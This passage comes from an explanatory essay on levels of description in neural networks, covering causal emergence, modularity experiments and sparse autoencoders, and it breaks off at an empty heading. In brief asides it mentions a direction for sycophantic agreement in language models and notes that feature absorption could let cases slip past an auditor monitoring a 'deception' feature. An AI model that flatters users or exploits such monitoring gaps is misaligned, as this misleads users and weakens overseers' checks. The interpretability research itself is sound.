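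The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts the calculation but doesn't accept that it measures causal power. Anyone who sets a coarse state also sets some fine state, so moving between scales changes only the description. Dewhurst thinks effective information is better understood as a way to find Dennett's real patterns and identify which is most useful for explanation.

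### Hoel's reply

Hoel answered Aaronson in *a primer on causal emergence*, in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that if both scales had to share one set of probabilities, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements behind each before we could say how strongly a light switch controls a bulb. People instead test a switch by trying each position equally often, as in a randomized trial, and a causal claim about switches should not depend on counting atoms.

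This is a good reason to try both positions of the switch equally often, but it does not show that the coarse description has more causal power. Someone who sets the switch to each position half the time also sets its atoms, with some probability for each arrangement. A full description of the atoms under those probabilities would carry at least as much information about the bulb.

The earlier paper offers a more interesting defense, comparing a system to a noisy telephone line. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a channel's capacity as the most information it can carry under the best choice of inputs. Engineers approach that limit with codes that use only signals the receiver can tell apart. Hoel argues that a coarse description works like such a code, and he grants that it does this by changing, or "warping", the probabilities of the interventions. The eight-state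 system has a capacity of 1 bit, and the coarse description reaches it. But that capacity is a property of the fine system, and one could find it by trying different probabilities for the eight states without grouping any of them.

Hoel also suggests that the probabilities may come from nature. If a system's surroundings push it into A and B about equally often, then the equal probabilities are a fact about its situation, not an experimenter's choice. The best scale would then be independent of the observer, though it could change if the system moved to new surroundings.

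Hoel thought a better criticism was to ask why anyone should trust this particular measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, therefore tried more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Their test system had 16 states in two groups of eight and jumped back and forth between the groups. They varied how random the jumps were, how much their effects overlapped, and how the experimenter chose the interventions. Every measure favored the two-group description in some conditions, mainly noisy ones. The only combination that never favored it was overall effective information with each state weighted by how often the system visits it. They acknowledge this as Aaronson's point.

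This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Comolatti and Hoel show that nearly all the measures combine the same two ingredients: how reliably a cause produces its effect and how much the effect depends on that cause. In the published version, *Consilience in Causation* (2025), they add that many of the measures are equivalent. They also fixed the two groups in advance, so they did not test whether searching with different measures would lead to the same scale.

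### From one best scale to a hierarchy

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives two reasons for revising the theory. The earlier version relied on uniform interventions, and it picked out one scale and ignored the others, although a computer's hardware, machine code and operating system all seem to matter. The new version starts from the finest description and merges states step by step. It discards groupings whose predictions do not match those of the fine system, which rules out cases like the lump of *a* and *b*. It then measures how much causal power each remaining merger adds.

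The score is now determinism minus degeneracy, which equals effective information divided by log₂ *n* and ranges from 0 to 1. In the eight-state example, one can merge the seven wandering states one at a time.

| States in the description | Effective information (bits) | New score | Gain from the last merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.18 | |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
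| 5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

Every merger produces a gain, and the last one provides about half of the total. Hoel calls such a system top-heavy. In other systems, the gains are larger at intermediate steps, and he measures how evenly they are spread across the steps.

Hoel still recommends uniform interventions at each scale but says the theory no longer depends on them. In his example, eight states form two separate groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. The eight-state and two-group descriptions each carry 1 bit, and their probabilities are compatible, as Aaronson demanded. There is no emergence under the old theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 for the eight states to 1 for the two groups.

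The new version escapes the original objection, but the improvement comes entirely from dividing by log₂ *n*, which is 3 for eight states and 1 for two. The coarse description carries the same information with fewer distinctions. The difference is also visible without logarithms, since the chance of any particular next state is 1/4 while the next group is certain, and a broad outcome is easier to bring about than a narrow one. A description that makes no unnecessary distinctions is useful, and whether one exists is a fact about the system. But this is close to Dennett's test of a shorter description, and calling it additional causation requires a further argument.

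Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extended the method from one sequence of mergers to all possible sequences. A scale now counts only if it scores higher than every finer scale that can be merged into it. They tried this on a system of five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where the system ends up. Of the 52 ways to group five states, only five added any causal power. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks added the most.

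They also designed systems in which only one coarse scale adds anything. Whether there is a single privileged scale, a few useful ones or a broad spread therefore depends on the system, and anyone who accepts the score can calculate the answer. This account fits the computer better than the original theory did. It also means a high score for one level is no longer evidence against the others.

### The claim for intermediate scales

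Liang Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, makes a much more general claim, that causal power peaks at an intermediate scale in a broad class of systems with local interactions. The argument concerns a grid whose cells affect only nearby cells, described by the average over blocks of side *l*. Larger blocks average out more noise. But influence travels only a limited distance in one step, so Chen assumes that a very large block can't respond to an intervention as a whole. If *s* is the strength of a block's response and *d* the number of dimensions, the information depends on

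*s*² × *l*^*d*,

which rises while noise is the main problem and falls once *s* shrinks fast enough.

Chen tested this on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each cell points up or down and tends to align with its neighbors. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, effective information rose from 0.03 bits for single cells to 1.46 for blocks 16 cells wide, then fell to 1.08 for blocks 32 cells wide. In a simulation of 400 agents that follow chemical trails, it peaked at 0.86 bits for blocks of 8, but this peak is weak, since blocks of 2 reached 0.76 and each figure has a standard error of 0.05.

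The proof has serious gaps. It shows that a lower bound on effective information has a peak, but effective information itself may not have one. The proof also assumes that the response *s* shrinks as blocks grow. In Chen's formula for diffusion, *s* ≈ 1 − *c*/*l*², *s* instead rises toward 1, because the average over a larger region changes more slowly.

Even the simulated peaks depend on more than the grid. In the Ising model, the best block size fell to 8 at a lower temperature and to about 4 at a higher one, and Chen expects the best size to depend also on how far ahead one wants to control the system.

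Chen suggests that language models may be easiest to understand and control at the level of "functional modules", between single weights and the whole model, but does not test this. The assumption of local interactions is also doubtful for language models, because attention and the residual stream provide long-range links.

### What researchers have computed for trained networks

"Emergent abilities" in language models are usually abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues for reserving "emergent" for cases where a network also forms new coarse-grained internal representations. That usage would be closer to Hoel's, but no published study appears to have calculated effective information across the levels of a large language model.

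The closest work has used smaller networks. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, trained a network to forecast air pollution, then treated it as a system to intervene on and calculated how much each monitoring station influenced the others, alone and in combination. This maps the influences between places according to the network, but it doesn't rank neurons against larger units inside the network. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) describes a method that uses a network to search for a good coarse description of another system.

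Other studies of activations use different measures. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that emergence in the activations of reinforcement learning agents predicts their final reward. There, emergence is the information that the whole carries about the future beyond what any subset of its parts does. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) follows a similar quantity during the training of a small network:

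Ψ = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ *I*(*Y*ᵢ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V* is a learned summary of the network, *Y*ᵢ is the state of neuron *i*, and *I* is the mutual information between two variables. If many neurons carry the same information, the sum counts it once for each neuron, so Ψ can be negative in a large network even when the summary predicts well. Hoel objects to measures of this type because they depend on how varied the observed activity is, and not only on what causes what.

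Searching every possible scale of a large model for the best one is infeasible. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Ten binary neurons have 1,024 joint states, and there are about 10^308 ways to divide those into just two groups. A layer of 4,000 binary neurons has about 10^1204 states, too many to list, let alone to set the layer to each one in turn, and real activations take many more than two values. Hoel and Jansma have shortcuts that avoid trying every grouping, but these start from a table of transitions between the fine states, which would be too large to write down for a language model.

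Researchers could still compare a few candidate descriptions, such as single attention heads, groups of heads, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' direction for false agreement. They could set each one to various values and measure how much information the reply carries about the value they set. They would first have to choose the probability of each value. If they set activations uniformly at random, no text would produce most of the resulting patterns, and the score would depend on the range they allowed. Comolatti and Hoel prefer small changes that keep the system close to its actual state. A language model's state depends on the prompt, so the level that scores highest on casual conversations might not score highest on legal questions.

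To meet Aaronson's objection, the researchers would also have to use compatible probabilities for every description. A description that summarizes another can then have at most as much information as the original, so it scores higher only if the researchers penalize each extra distinction. Hoel's division by log₂ *n* is one such penalty. An engineer who wants a quick fix and an auditor who wants a guarantee might reasonably choose different penalties.

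## Whether trained networks divide into modules

Nobody can compute Hoel's score for a large network, but researchers can test more directly whether a network has natural parts. A module is a part that serves one function and can be disabled without harming the rest of the network. If trained networks consist of modules, the module is a promising level of description between the single neuron and the whole model, because researchers could study each module on its own.

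Simon's watchmaker argument gives no reason to expect modules in a network trained by gradient descent, so we need experiments to find out whether they form. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a part. Researchers have looked for groups of neurons and for groups of directions in activation space, and they have had more success with directions.

### Early work on clusters of neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of the link between two neurons. They asked whether the graph falls into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, regardless of what the neurons respond to. This criterion is close to Simon's definition of near-decomposability.

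Their measure is the normalized cut. For groups *X*₁ to *X*ₖ,

n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ) / vol(*X*ᵢ),

where *W*(*X*ᵢ) is the total strength of the links that leave group *i*, and vol(*X*ᵢ) adds up the strengths of all the links of each neuron in the group. A low value means well-separated groups. For the two rooms of Simon's building, the n-cut is about 0.04 when the coupling *e* between rooms is 0.01, and 1 when *e* is 0.5.

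Filan and colleagues usually looked for 12 groups, so the n-cut could be anywhere from 0 to 12. Small image classifiers had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and training usually lowered them. But any unevenness in the weights produces some clustering, so the team also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were typically more clustered than their shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers were also more clustered than their shuffled copies, but mid-sized ones mostly were not. These comparisons show that the grouping is not due to chance, but they don't show that it is strong, because a network can be more clustered than every shuffled copy and still be only slightly clustered.

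It was harder to establish whether the groups had separate functions. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of small images placed side by side. In one version, both images belonged to the same class, which the network had to name. In the other, the classes differed, and the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The second task favors processing each half separately. Networks trained on it were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, as predicted, but they were not more clustered in absolute terms.

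Weights can also form large patterns for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) derived from the rules of gradient descent that two weights in adjacent layers reinforce each other if they share a neuron, while neurons in the same layer compete. A neuron that is slightly stronger than others in its layer therefore tends to increase its lead. The strongest neurons in each layer form a channel from input to output that is alternately wide and narrow from one layer to the next. They found such channels in networks trained on handwritten digits, wine ratings, house prices and artificial data, provided the initial weights were nearly uniform.

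The channels may still matter for performance, since badly trained networks lacked them. But shuffling the weights would break up a channel, so a network could look more organized than its shuffled copies even if its groups did not have different functions. Researchers have to disable a group to find out what it does.

### From neurons to subspaces

Neurologists have long used brain damage to work out how the brain divides into parts. Their best evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs only one function and damage to a second region impairs only another. Saha and colleagues applied this standard to artificial networks. They suspected that other researchers had often missed modules by looking only at neurons.

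Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one function uses a quantity *a* while another uses *b*. If the first neuron's activation is *a* and the second's is *b*, disabling a neuron removes one function and spares the other. But if the activations are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, disabling either neuron damages both functions, even though *a* and *b* are as separate as before. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers them. If the activations are *a* + *b* and *b*, no rotation works, because the directions that give *a* and *b* are not at right angles. Recovering *a* then means subtracting the second activation from the first, which requires a map that can also stretch and skew the space.

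Saha and colleagues accordingly distinguish three kinds of modularity, each of which includes the one before it. A network has unit-level modularity if one can sort its neurons into groups with separate functions. It has orthogonal modularity if one can separate the functions after a rotation, and linear modularity if one can do so after any reversible linear map, with a limit on how much the map may distort the space. In each case, a map *Q* turns the activations *h* into

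*Qh* = (*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_rest),

where *z*_A should serve function A, *z*_B should serve function B, and *z*_rest contains everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in activation space.

For networks with explicit tasks, a search adjusts *Q* until a simple readout can perform task A from *z*_A alone and task B from *z*_B alone. The researchers then run the whole network on new trials, set one block to zero at every step, and measure how much the accuracy on each task falls. Their double-dissociation score is

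max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop).

In one experiment, networks received noisy motion and color inputs together and had to judge whichever one a signal indicated. Intact networks were right about 87 percent of the time on both. Disabling the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion to 50.8 percent and left color at 83.6. Disabling the color subspace cut accuracy on color to 55.8 percent and left motion at 84.6. On these averages, the intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger unintended drop is 3.6. Subtracting that from the smaller intended drop gives a score of 0.278. This is better than it looks, because guessing would be right half the time, which limits the highest score one could expect here to about 0.37.

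### Modules that neurons do not show

The main experiment used recurrent networks, which update the same 256 neurons at every time step. Each network learned 11 tasks from research on cognition. Two of these tasks, Anti and DM1, have no computation in common. In Anti, the network had to indicate the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it had to report the stronger of two stimuli.

Saha and colleagues trained one set of networks with the softplus activation function, which is never negative and keeps growing as a neuron's input grows, and another set with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74 percent of neurons varied mostly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30 percent in the tanh networks. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had seen the same difference in 2019 and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure.

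| How the parts are chosen | Score in softplus networks | Score in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks have modules, but these modules are not groups of neurons. Even a search for the best way to sort the neurons into modules scored only 0.08. Small differences in the table mean little because the searches are imperfect. A general linear map can do anything a rotation can, so it must have scored lower in softplus networks because the search missed the best map.

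In the motion and color task, only the general linear map separated the functions. Neurons and rotations failed to separate them at every subspace size the researchers tried. So no single kind of part suits every network. An auditor who examined only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the tanh networks have no separable functions.

Searching for the direction that best predicts a variable, a common way of finding features, can turn up directions that the network does not depend on. On the same task, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for color. Both predicted well, with an *R*² of about 0.77 (where 1 is perfect), and they were almost at right angles. Yet removing either one changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The subspaces it did depend on needed about 15 dimensions.

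### Weaker evidence for language models

The evidence for modules is different for vision and language models. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate a sentence's grammar and meaning into two subspaces, using paraphrases and sentences with the same structure but different words. They tested each subspace by retrieval. To test the meaning subspace, for example, they hid one paraphrase among 70 sentences that shared the original's structure and checked whether the paraphrase was the original's nearest neighbor.

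The largest language model they tested was GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. They scored each property from 0, if both subspaces retrieve it equally well, to 1, if only the intended subspace does. Groups of neurons scored 0 for both grammar and meaning. Rotation raised the scores to 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and a general linear map raised them to 0.95 and 0.79. Vision models gave a similar pattern for the content and style of images, except for the ResNet family, where style was hard to separate by any method.

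These tests show that a linear map can separate the information, but not that the model uses it separately. The abstract describes the results for vision and language models as dissociations under ablation, but the main experiments on those models measured retrieval and correlations between activations. The further "ablations" on a vision model varied the search, for instance by shuffling the labels, and disabled nothing in the model. This matters because the motion direction also carried the right information, yet removing it had almost no effect. Saha and colleagues propose the missing experiment, which is to remove the content subspace and see whether a vision model can still judge textures but no longer recognize objects.

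They also found that the content subspace better predicted brain activity in the higher visual areas of people looking at the same images, while the style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas. This is a useful check from outside the model, but it too is about what the subspaces represent, not how the model uses them.

Vennemeyer and colleagues have already provided some evidence on sycophancy by intervening on separate directions for praise and agreement. This evidence is closer to a double dissociation than the evidence on retrieval is, but strengthening a behavior does not show which parts of the model the behavior depends on.

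### How far the question fixes the modules

The researchers choose the two functions before the search begins, and a flexible enough map might separate almost anything. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways. In the motion and color networks, learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that distorted the space by the same amount and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

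Pairs of overlapping tasks are an even better control. One pair matched DM1 with a version that had a delay between the stimuli, and another matched it with a version in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli. No linear map scored above 0.052 on either pair, even with the most favorable settings. The method also failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from the category of digit it showed, because the content determines the category.

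The question determines which division the researchers test, but whether that division works depends on the network, so the question does not create the modules. This combination of choice and fact, also present in the case of the squirrel and the oak, supports the view that a level of description can be privileged for one question.

A division into modules would be privileged for all questions only if the modules stayed the same when the question changed. Saha and colleagues report results for three of the 55 possible pairs of their eleven tasks. If the network has an Anti module, the search should find the same subspace whether it separates Anti from DM1 or from some other task. They did not run this comparison, and they list divisions into more than two functions as an open problem. The division also leaves part of the network outside both modules. In the motion and color networks, disabling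 this part reduced accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 percent, so a description of only the two modules would omit something that both functions need.

The recurrent networks may also be an unusually easy case, because an input specifies which of the 11 tasks to perform. A language model gets no such label, and a user may ask for a fact, hint at an opinion and hope for reassurance in the same sentence.

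### Where decomposition fails

A stricter test requires that the parts together reproduce the whole. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They made one component for each class by removing neurons from the original network, then took the answer from the component with the highest score.

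They call a network decomposable if the result meets three conditions. The components together must disagree with the original network on no more than 10 percent of difficult inputs, defined as the fifth of inputs on which the original network was least decided. Any two components, with sets of neurons *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ, must not overlap too much:

|*S*ᵢ ∩ *S*ⱼ| / |*S*ᵢ ∪ *S*ⱼ| ≤ 0.5.

Each component must also be at least 30 percent smaller than the original network. The first condition rules out divisions that ruin the network's decisions, and the other two rule out copying the network once for each class.

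Only one of the four main cases passed, a small version of the 2018 language model BERT that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. Its components disagreed with it on 5.2 percent of the difficult inputs. The same type of model, sorting news articles into four classes, failed with 21.3 percent disagreement. Two image classifiers also failed because their components either changed too many decisions or were nearly identical to one another. On the encyclopedia entries, one standard pruning method changed only 1 percent of decisions, but any two components shared 99 percent of their neurons.

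Lee and colleagues conclude that language models tend to be decomposable and vision models do not. One success and one failure in language models are too little evidence for this, particularly since both came from the same architecture. They acknowledge that the two language tasks differ in several ways that could explain the result. A failure is also hard to interpret, because another way of choosing neurons might have found a division that their method missed.

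Even the successful case is not very modular. Each of the 14 components kept half of the neurons, so the average neuron belonged to seven components and was hardly part of a module. Two random halves would share a quarter of all neurons and use three quarters between them, for an overlap of one third. The largest overlap between any two components was 0.36, so they were about as distinct as random halves. Halves this different could still each recognize a class.

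Lee and colleagues also fixed the components in advance, one for each class. A network that divides well in some other way, for instance into a part that recognizes names and a part that recognizes topics, might still fail their test.

### Ordinary training on a modular task

If networks do not always have modules, one might blame the tasks, since a task that does not divide gives training no reason to divide the network. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, ruled this out with a task that divides perfectly. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons received four unrelated numbers and had to compute a different function of each:

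*y*₁ = *f*₁(*x*₁), *y*₂ = *f*₂(*x*₂), *y*₃ = *f*₃(*x*₃), *y*₄ = *f*₄(*x*₄).

Ordinary training did not produce four separate small networks, which would be an ideal solution. The trained network mixed the four inputs in its early layers and undid the mixing later. Its first output was in effect *f*₁(*x*₁) plus a function of the other three inputs whose parts canceled out. According to Qian and colleagues, this happens because there are vastly more ways to mix and unmix the inputs than to keep them apart, and training does not favor the rare solutions when all solutions give the right answers.

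They looked for modules by grouping neurons that receive similar inputs. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that such a network might still be modular in a rotated set of directions, since mixing followed by unmixing hid the modules in the tanh networks. The finding is secure for neurons, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary training also fails to produce separate subspaces.

### Noise that makes neurons matter

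Qian and colleagues could produce modules by adding noise to the neurons during training, but only if the noise grew with each neuron's activity. Noise of constant size had no such effect. They explain the difference with a formula for the extra error that the noise causes in a network with one hidden layer. If *h*ⱼ is the activity of neuron *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is its weight to output *i*, σ is the strength of the noise, and the variance of the noise is proportional to |*h*ⱼ|^α, the extra error is

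Δ*L* = σ² Σⱼ |*h*ⱼ|^α Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ².

With constant noise, α is 0 and the penalty from the noise depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Rotating the activations doesn't change this sum, so a network that mixes its inputs has no larger penalty than one that keeps them separate. When α is 1 or 2, the penalty also depends on how active each neuron is, so mixing can increase it. Training the network without noise, but with a similar penalty equal to the product of activity and squared outgoing weights, also produced four modules.

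The penalized network mixed information only where the task required it. In one version of the task, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying the functions. Its first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the combination came at the end, the earlier layers kept four separate modules and only the last layer mixed them. The modules here follow the structure of the task closely, so they are more than a by-product of the penalty.

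Stronger noise gave clearer modules but larger errors on test inputs. The amount of data needed to find the modules also grew exponentially with the number of functions. Qian and colleagues estimate that if *m* examples are enough to learn one function, a network needs on the order of *D* × *m*^*D* examples to learn that *D* functions are separate. With *m* = 10, four functions would take about 40,000 examples, while a learner given the division beforehand could need only about 10. Once a network is modular, it tolerates noise better, which can offset some of these drawbacks.

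The activation function affected modularity here too. Modules were clear with a function that keeps growing with its input, and weaker with tanh and another function that levels off. Together with the difference between softplus and tanh networks, this result suggests that modules made of neurons depend on details of design and training that act on each neuron separately.

### Penalties on connections

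Developers can also penalize connections during training. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network on five calculations with two binary numbers: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). They penalized the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many weights to zero. After training, they set each weight to zero in turn to see which calculations it affected, then kept only the weights most important for one calculation.

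Without the penalty, the part they kept for each calculation was large and did not fully preserve that calculation. With a strong penalty, the part was much smaller, almost as accurate as the whole network on its own calculation, and worse on the others. Specialization developed mainly in the deepest of the three blocks of weights they tracked, where a score for how far each weight's influence concentrates on one calculation ended at 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with it. The calculations still largely shared the first block. Some specialization near the end of the network was to be expected because each calculation had its own outputs, but the penalty clearly increased it. Penalizing the squared weights instead, which shrinks weights without removing them, worked much less well.

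Other researchers have had less success with the same penalty. Qian and colleagues found that it left a simple network with few connections but no modules, and Filan and colleagues found that it made small networks less clustered relative to their shuffled copies. These results need not conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, who asked whether a weight matters for only one calculation, while the others asked whether neurons fall into groups. Researchers who use the word "module" for both may think they agree or disagree when they have measured different things.

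A penalty can also depend on the length of a connection. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applied such a penalty to small networks that control an agent moving on a grid. The researchers gave each neuron a position and occasionally swapped neurons to shorten the connections. The networks developed one module for each axis of movement. Disabling a module in a three-dimensional task cut forward and backward moves by 83 percent, and disabling one in another task cut up and down moves by 95 percent. In tasks with moving obstacles, disabling a module did not raise the share of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules still made sensible decisions.

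These are among the clearest modules produced in a trained network, but the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. When modules first appeared, reward had fallen by 0.8 percent in a task where the agent had to reach the right key, and by 11.4 and 12.5 percent in the two tasks with obstacles. In the key task, both modules needed the input that identified the right key, so they continued to use it however strong the penalty was.

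### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer into groups of neurons and let only the most active group respond to each image. Training rewarded the network for choosing one group decisively and for using all the groups about equally often, but did not specify which images should go to which group.

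An image classifier with four groups in one layer was 57.8 percent accurate, compared with 58.8 percent for an ordinary network. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The most active group carried 0.65 units of information about the image's class, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary network.

When the researchers removed the groups, the difference was much smaller. They assigned each class to the group that responded to it most often, removed that group, and compared the fall in accuracy on its own classes with the fall on the others. They did this for both an ordinary network and one trained to have clustered weights.

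| Network | Layer | Fall on the group's own classes (points) | Fall on other classes (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing groups | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustered weights | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competing groups | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clustered weights | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |

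Competition barely increased the difference in the second layer but had a clear effect in the third. Some difference is expected in any network, because removing the neurons that respond most strongly to a class usually hurts performance on that class most. The clustered network did well on this test even though its most active group carried almost no information about the class, but a few of its groups accounted for most of the classes. A group can therefore look specialized by one measure and not by another, and measures that record only when a group is active are easier to satisfy.

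Rossigneux and Haroun also chose the number of groups. Networks with 4, 8 and 16 groups all worked, with accuracies of 57.9, 57.8 and 56.8 percent. Classes that shared a group in the four-group network were about twice as likely as chance to share one in the eight-group network, although the researchers trained the two networks separately. The networks seem to have learned related divisions at different levels of detail, and the results give no reason to call any of the three numbers the natural one.

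### Modules and Simon's definition

The grid-walking networks come closest to Simon's definition. Under the strongest penalties, some of their modules lost all connection with one another, which is more separation than the definition requires. The clusters that Filan and colleagues found have the form Simon described, but they may be only slightly better separated than the rest of the network. The components of the BERT classifier do not fit the definition, because the average neuron belongs to seven of them, and each part of a nearly decomposable system belongs to only one group.

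The subspaces in the recurrent networks are harder to judge. A double dissociation shows that neither of two tasks needs the subspace the other uses. It does not measure how strongly the two subspaces affect each other while the network runs, and they could interact a good deal in ways that do not matter for either task. Saha and colleagues' modules therefore pass the test of separation for particular pairs of functions, but they have not been shown to be nearly decomposable.

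Simon's theory also implies that each group settles internally before it has much effect on the others. No published study appears to have tested this for modules in a trained network. Recurrent networks would be a good place to start because they apply the same weights at every step, as Ando and Simon's theorem assumes, although they don't meet its assumption of linearity. Researchers could briefly disturb the Anti subspace, then measure how long the disturbance takes to settle there and how much of it reaches the DM1 subspace in the meantime. They could also replace one subspace with a single summary value and see how well the network works.

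If the disturbance spread before it settled, an engineer could still use the modules to remove one function and keep another. But a short list of module states would not be enough to predict the network's behavior. Rooms were a good level of description for Simon's building because they made that kind of prediction possible.

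## Sparse autoencoders and the search for basic features

Saha and colleagues had to choose two functions before looking for the subspaces that serve them. Other researchers have tried to find a network's parts without first deciding what those parts should do. They hope that every activation is a sum of a few basic features, and that an automatic procedure can recover all the features the network uses. Researchers could then describe anything the network does using the same set of features, much as chemists describe every substance using the same set of elements.

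### Why features looked like atoms

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model whose MLP had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so its activation was little help in working out what an input was about.

They explain such neurons by superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions then overlap slightly, but this causes few errors if only a few features are present at once. On this account, the neurons are an awkward set of axes, and the network's real units are a "basic set" of directions. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

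Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model would never lie. Such a check would require a list that is complete and stays the same each time someone compiles it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) include both requirements in their definition of canonical units, which must be unique, complete and atomic (having no smaller parts).

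Uniqueness is similar to the test of agreement, and completeness is similar to the test of sufficiency. But a privileged level does not need atomic units. In Simon's building, the room is the right unit for slow changes in temperature even though it contains cubicles.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *f* of *m* numbers, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation:

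*f* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec.

Training sets the values of *W* and *b*, and the function σ turns negative numbers into zeros. Each number in *f* corresponds to one column of *W*_dec, which is a direction in activation space. These columns form the dictionary, and each is a candidate feature. The decoder rebuilds an activation by multiplying each direction by its number in *f*, then adding the results and a constant.

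Training minimizes

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once. *S*(*f*) is often the sum of the numbers in *f*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could rebuild the activations from meaningless mixtures. TopK, a popular variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *f*.

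The researcher also has to choose *m*, the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this size is a setting of the method, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace a general feature with several specific ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters in base64, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

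In feature absorption, a general feature survives but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. Turning off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. Turning it off had no significant effect if they had already removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

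The gap comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions *s* and *w*, at right angles and of length 1, and the activation for "short" is *s* + *w*. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points along (*s* + *w*)/√2, it can rebuild the activation alone at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the second, in which the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short".

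Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. An auditor monitoring a "deception" feature could therefore miss cases that a more specific feature had absorbed.

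### Dictionary size as grain

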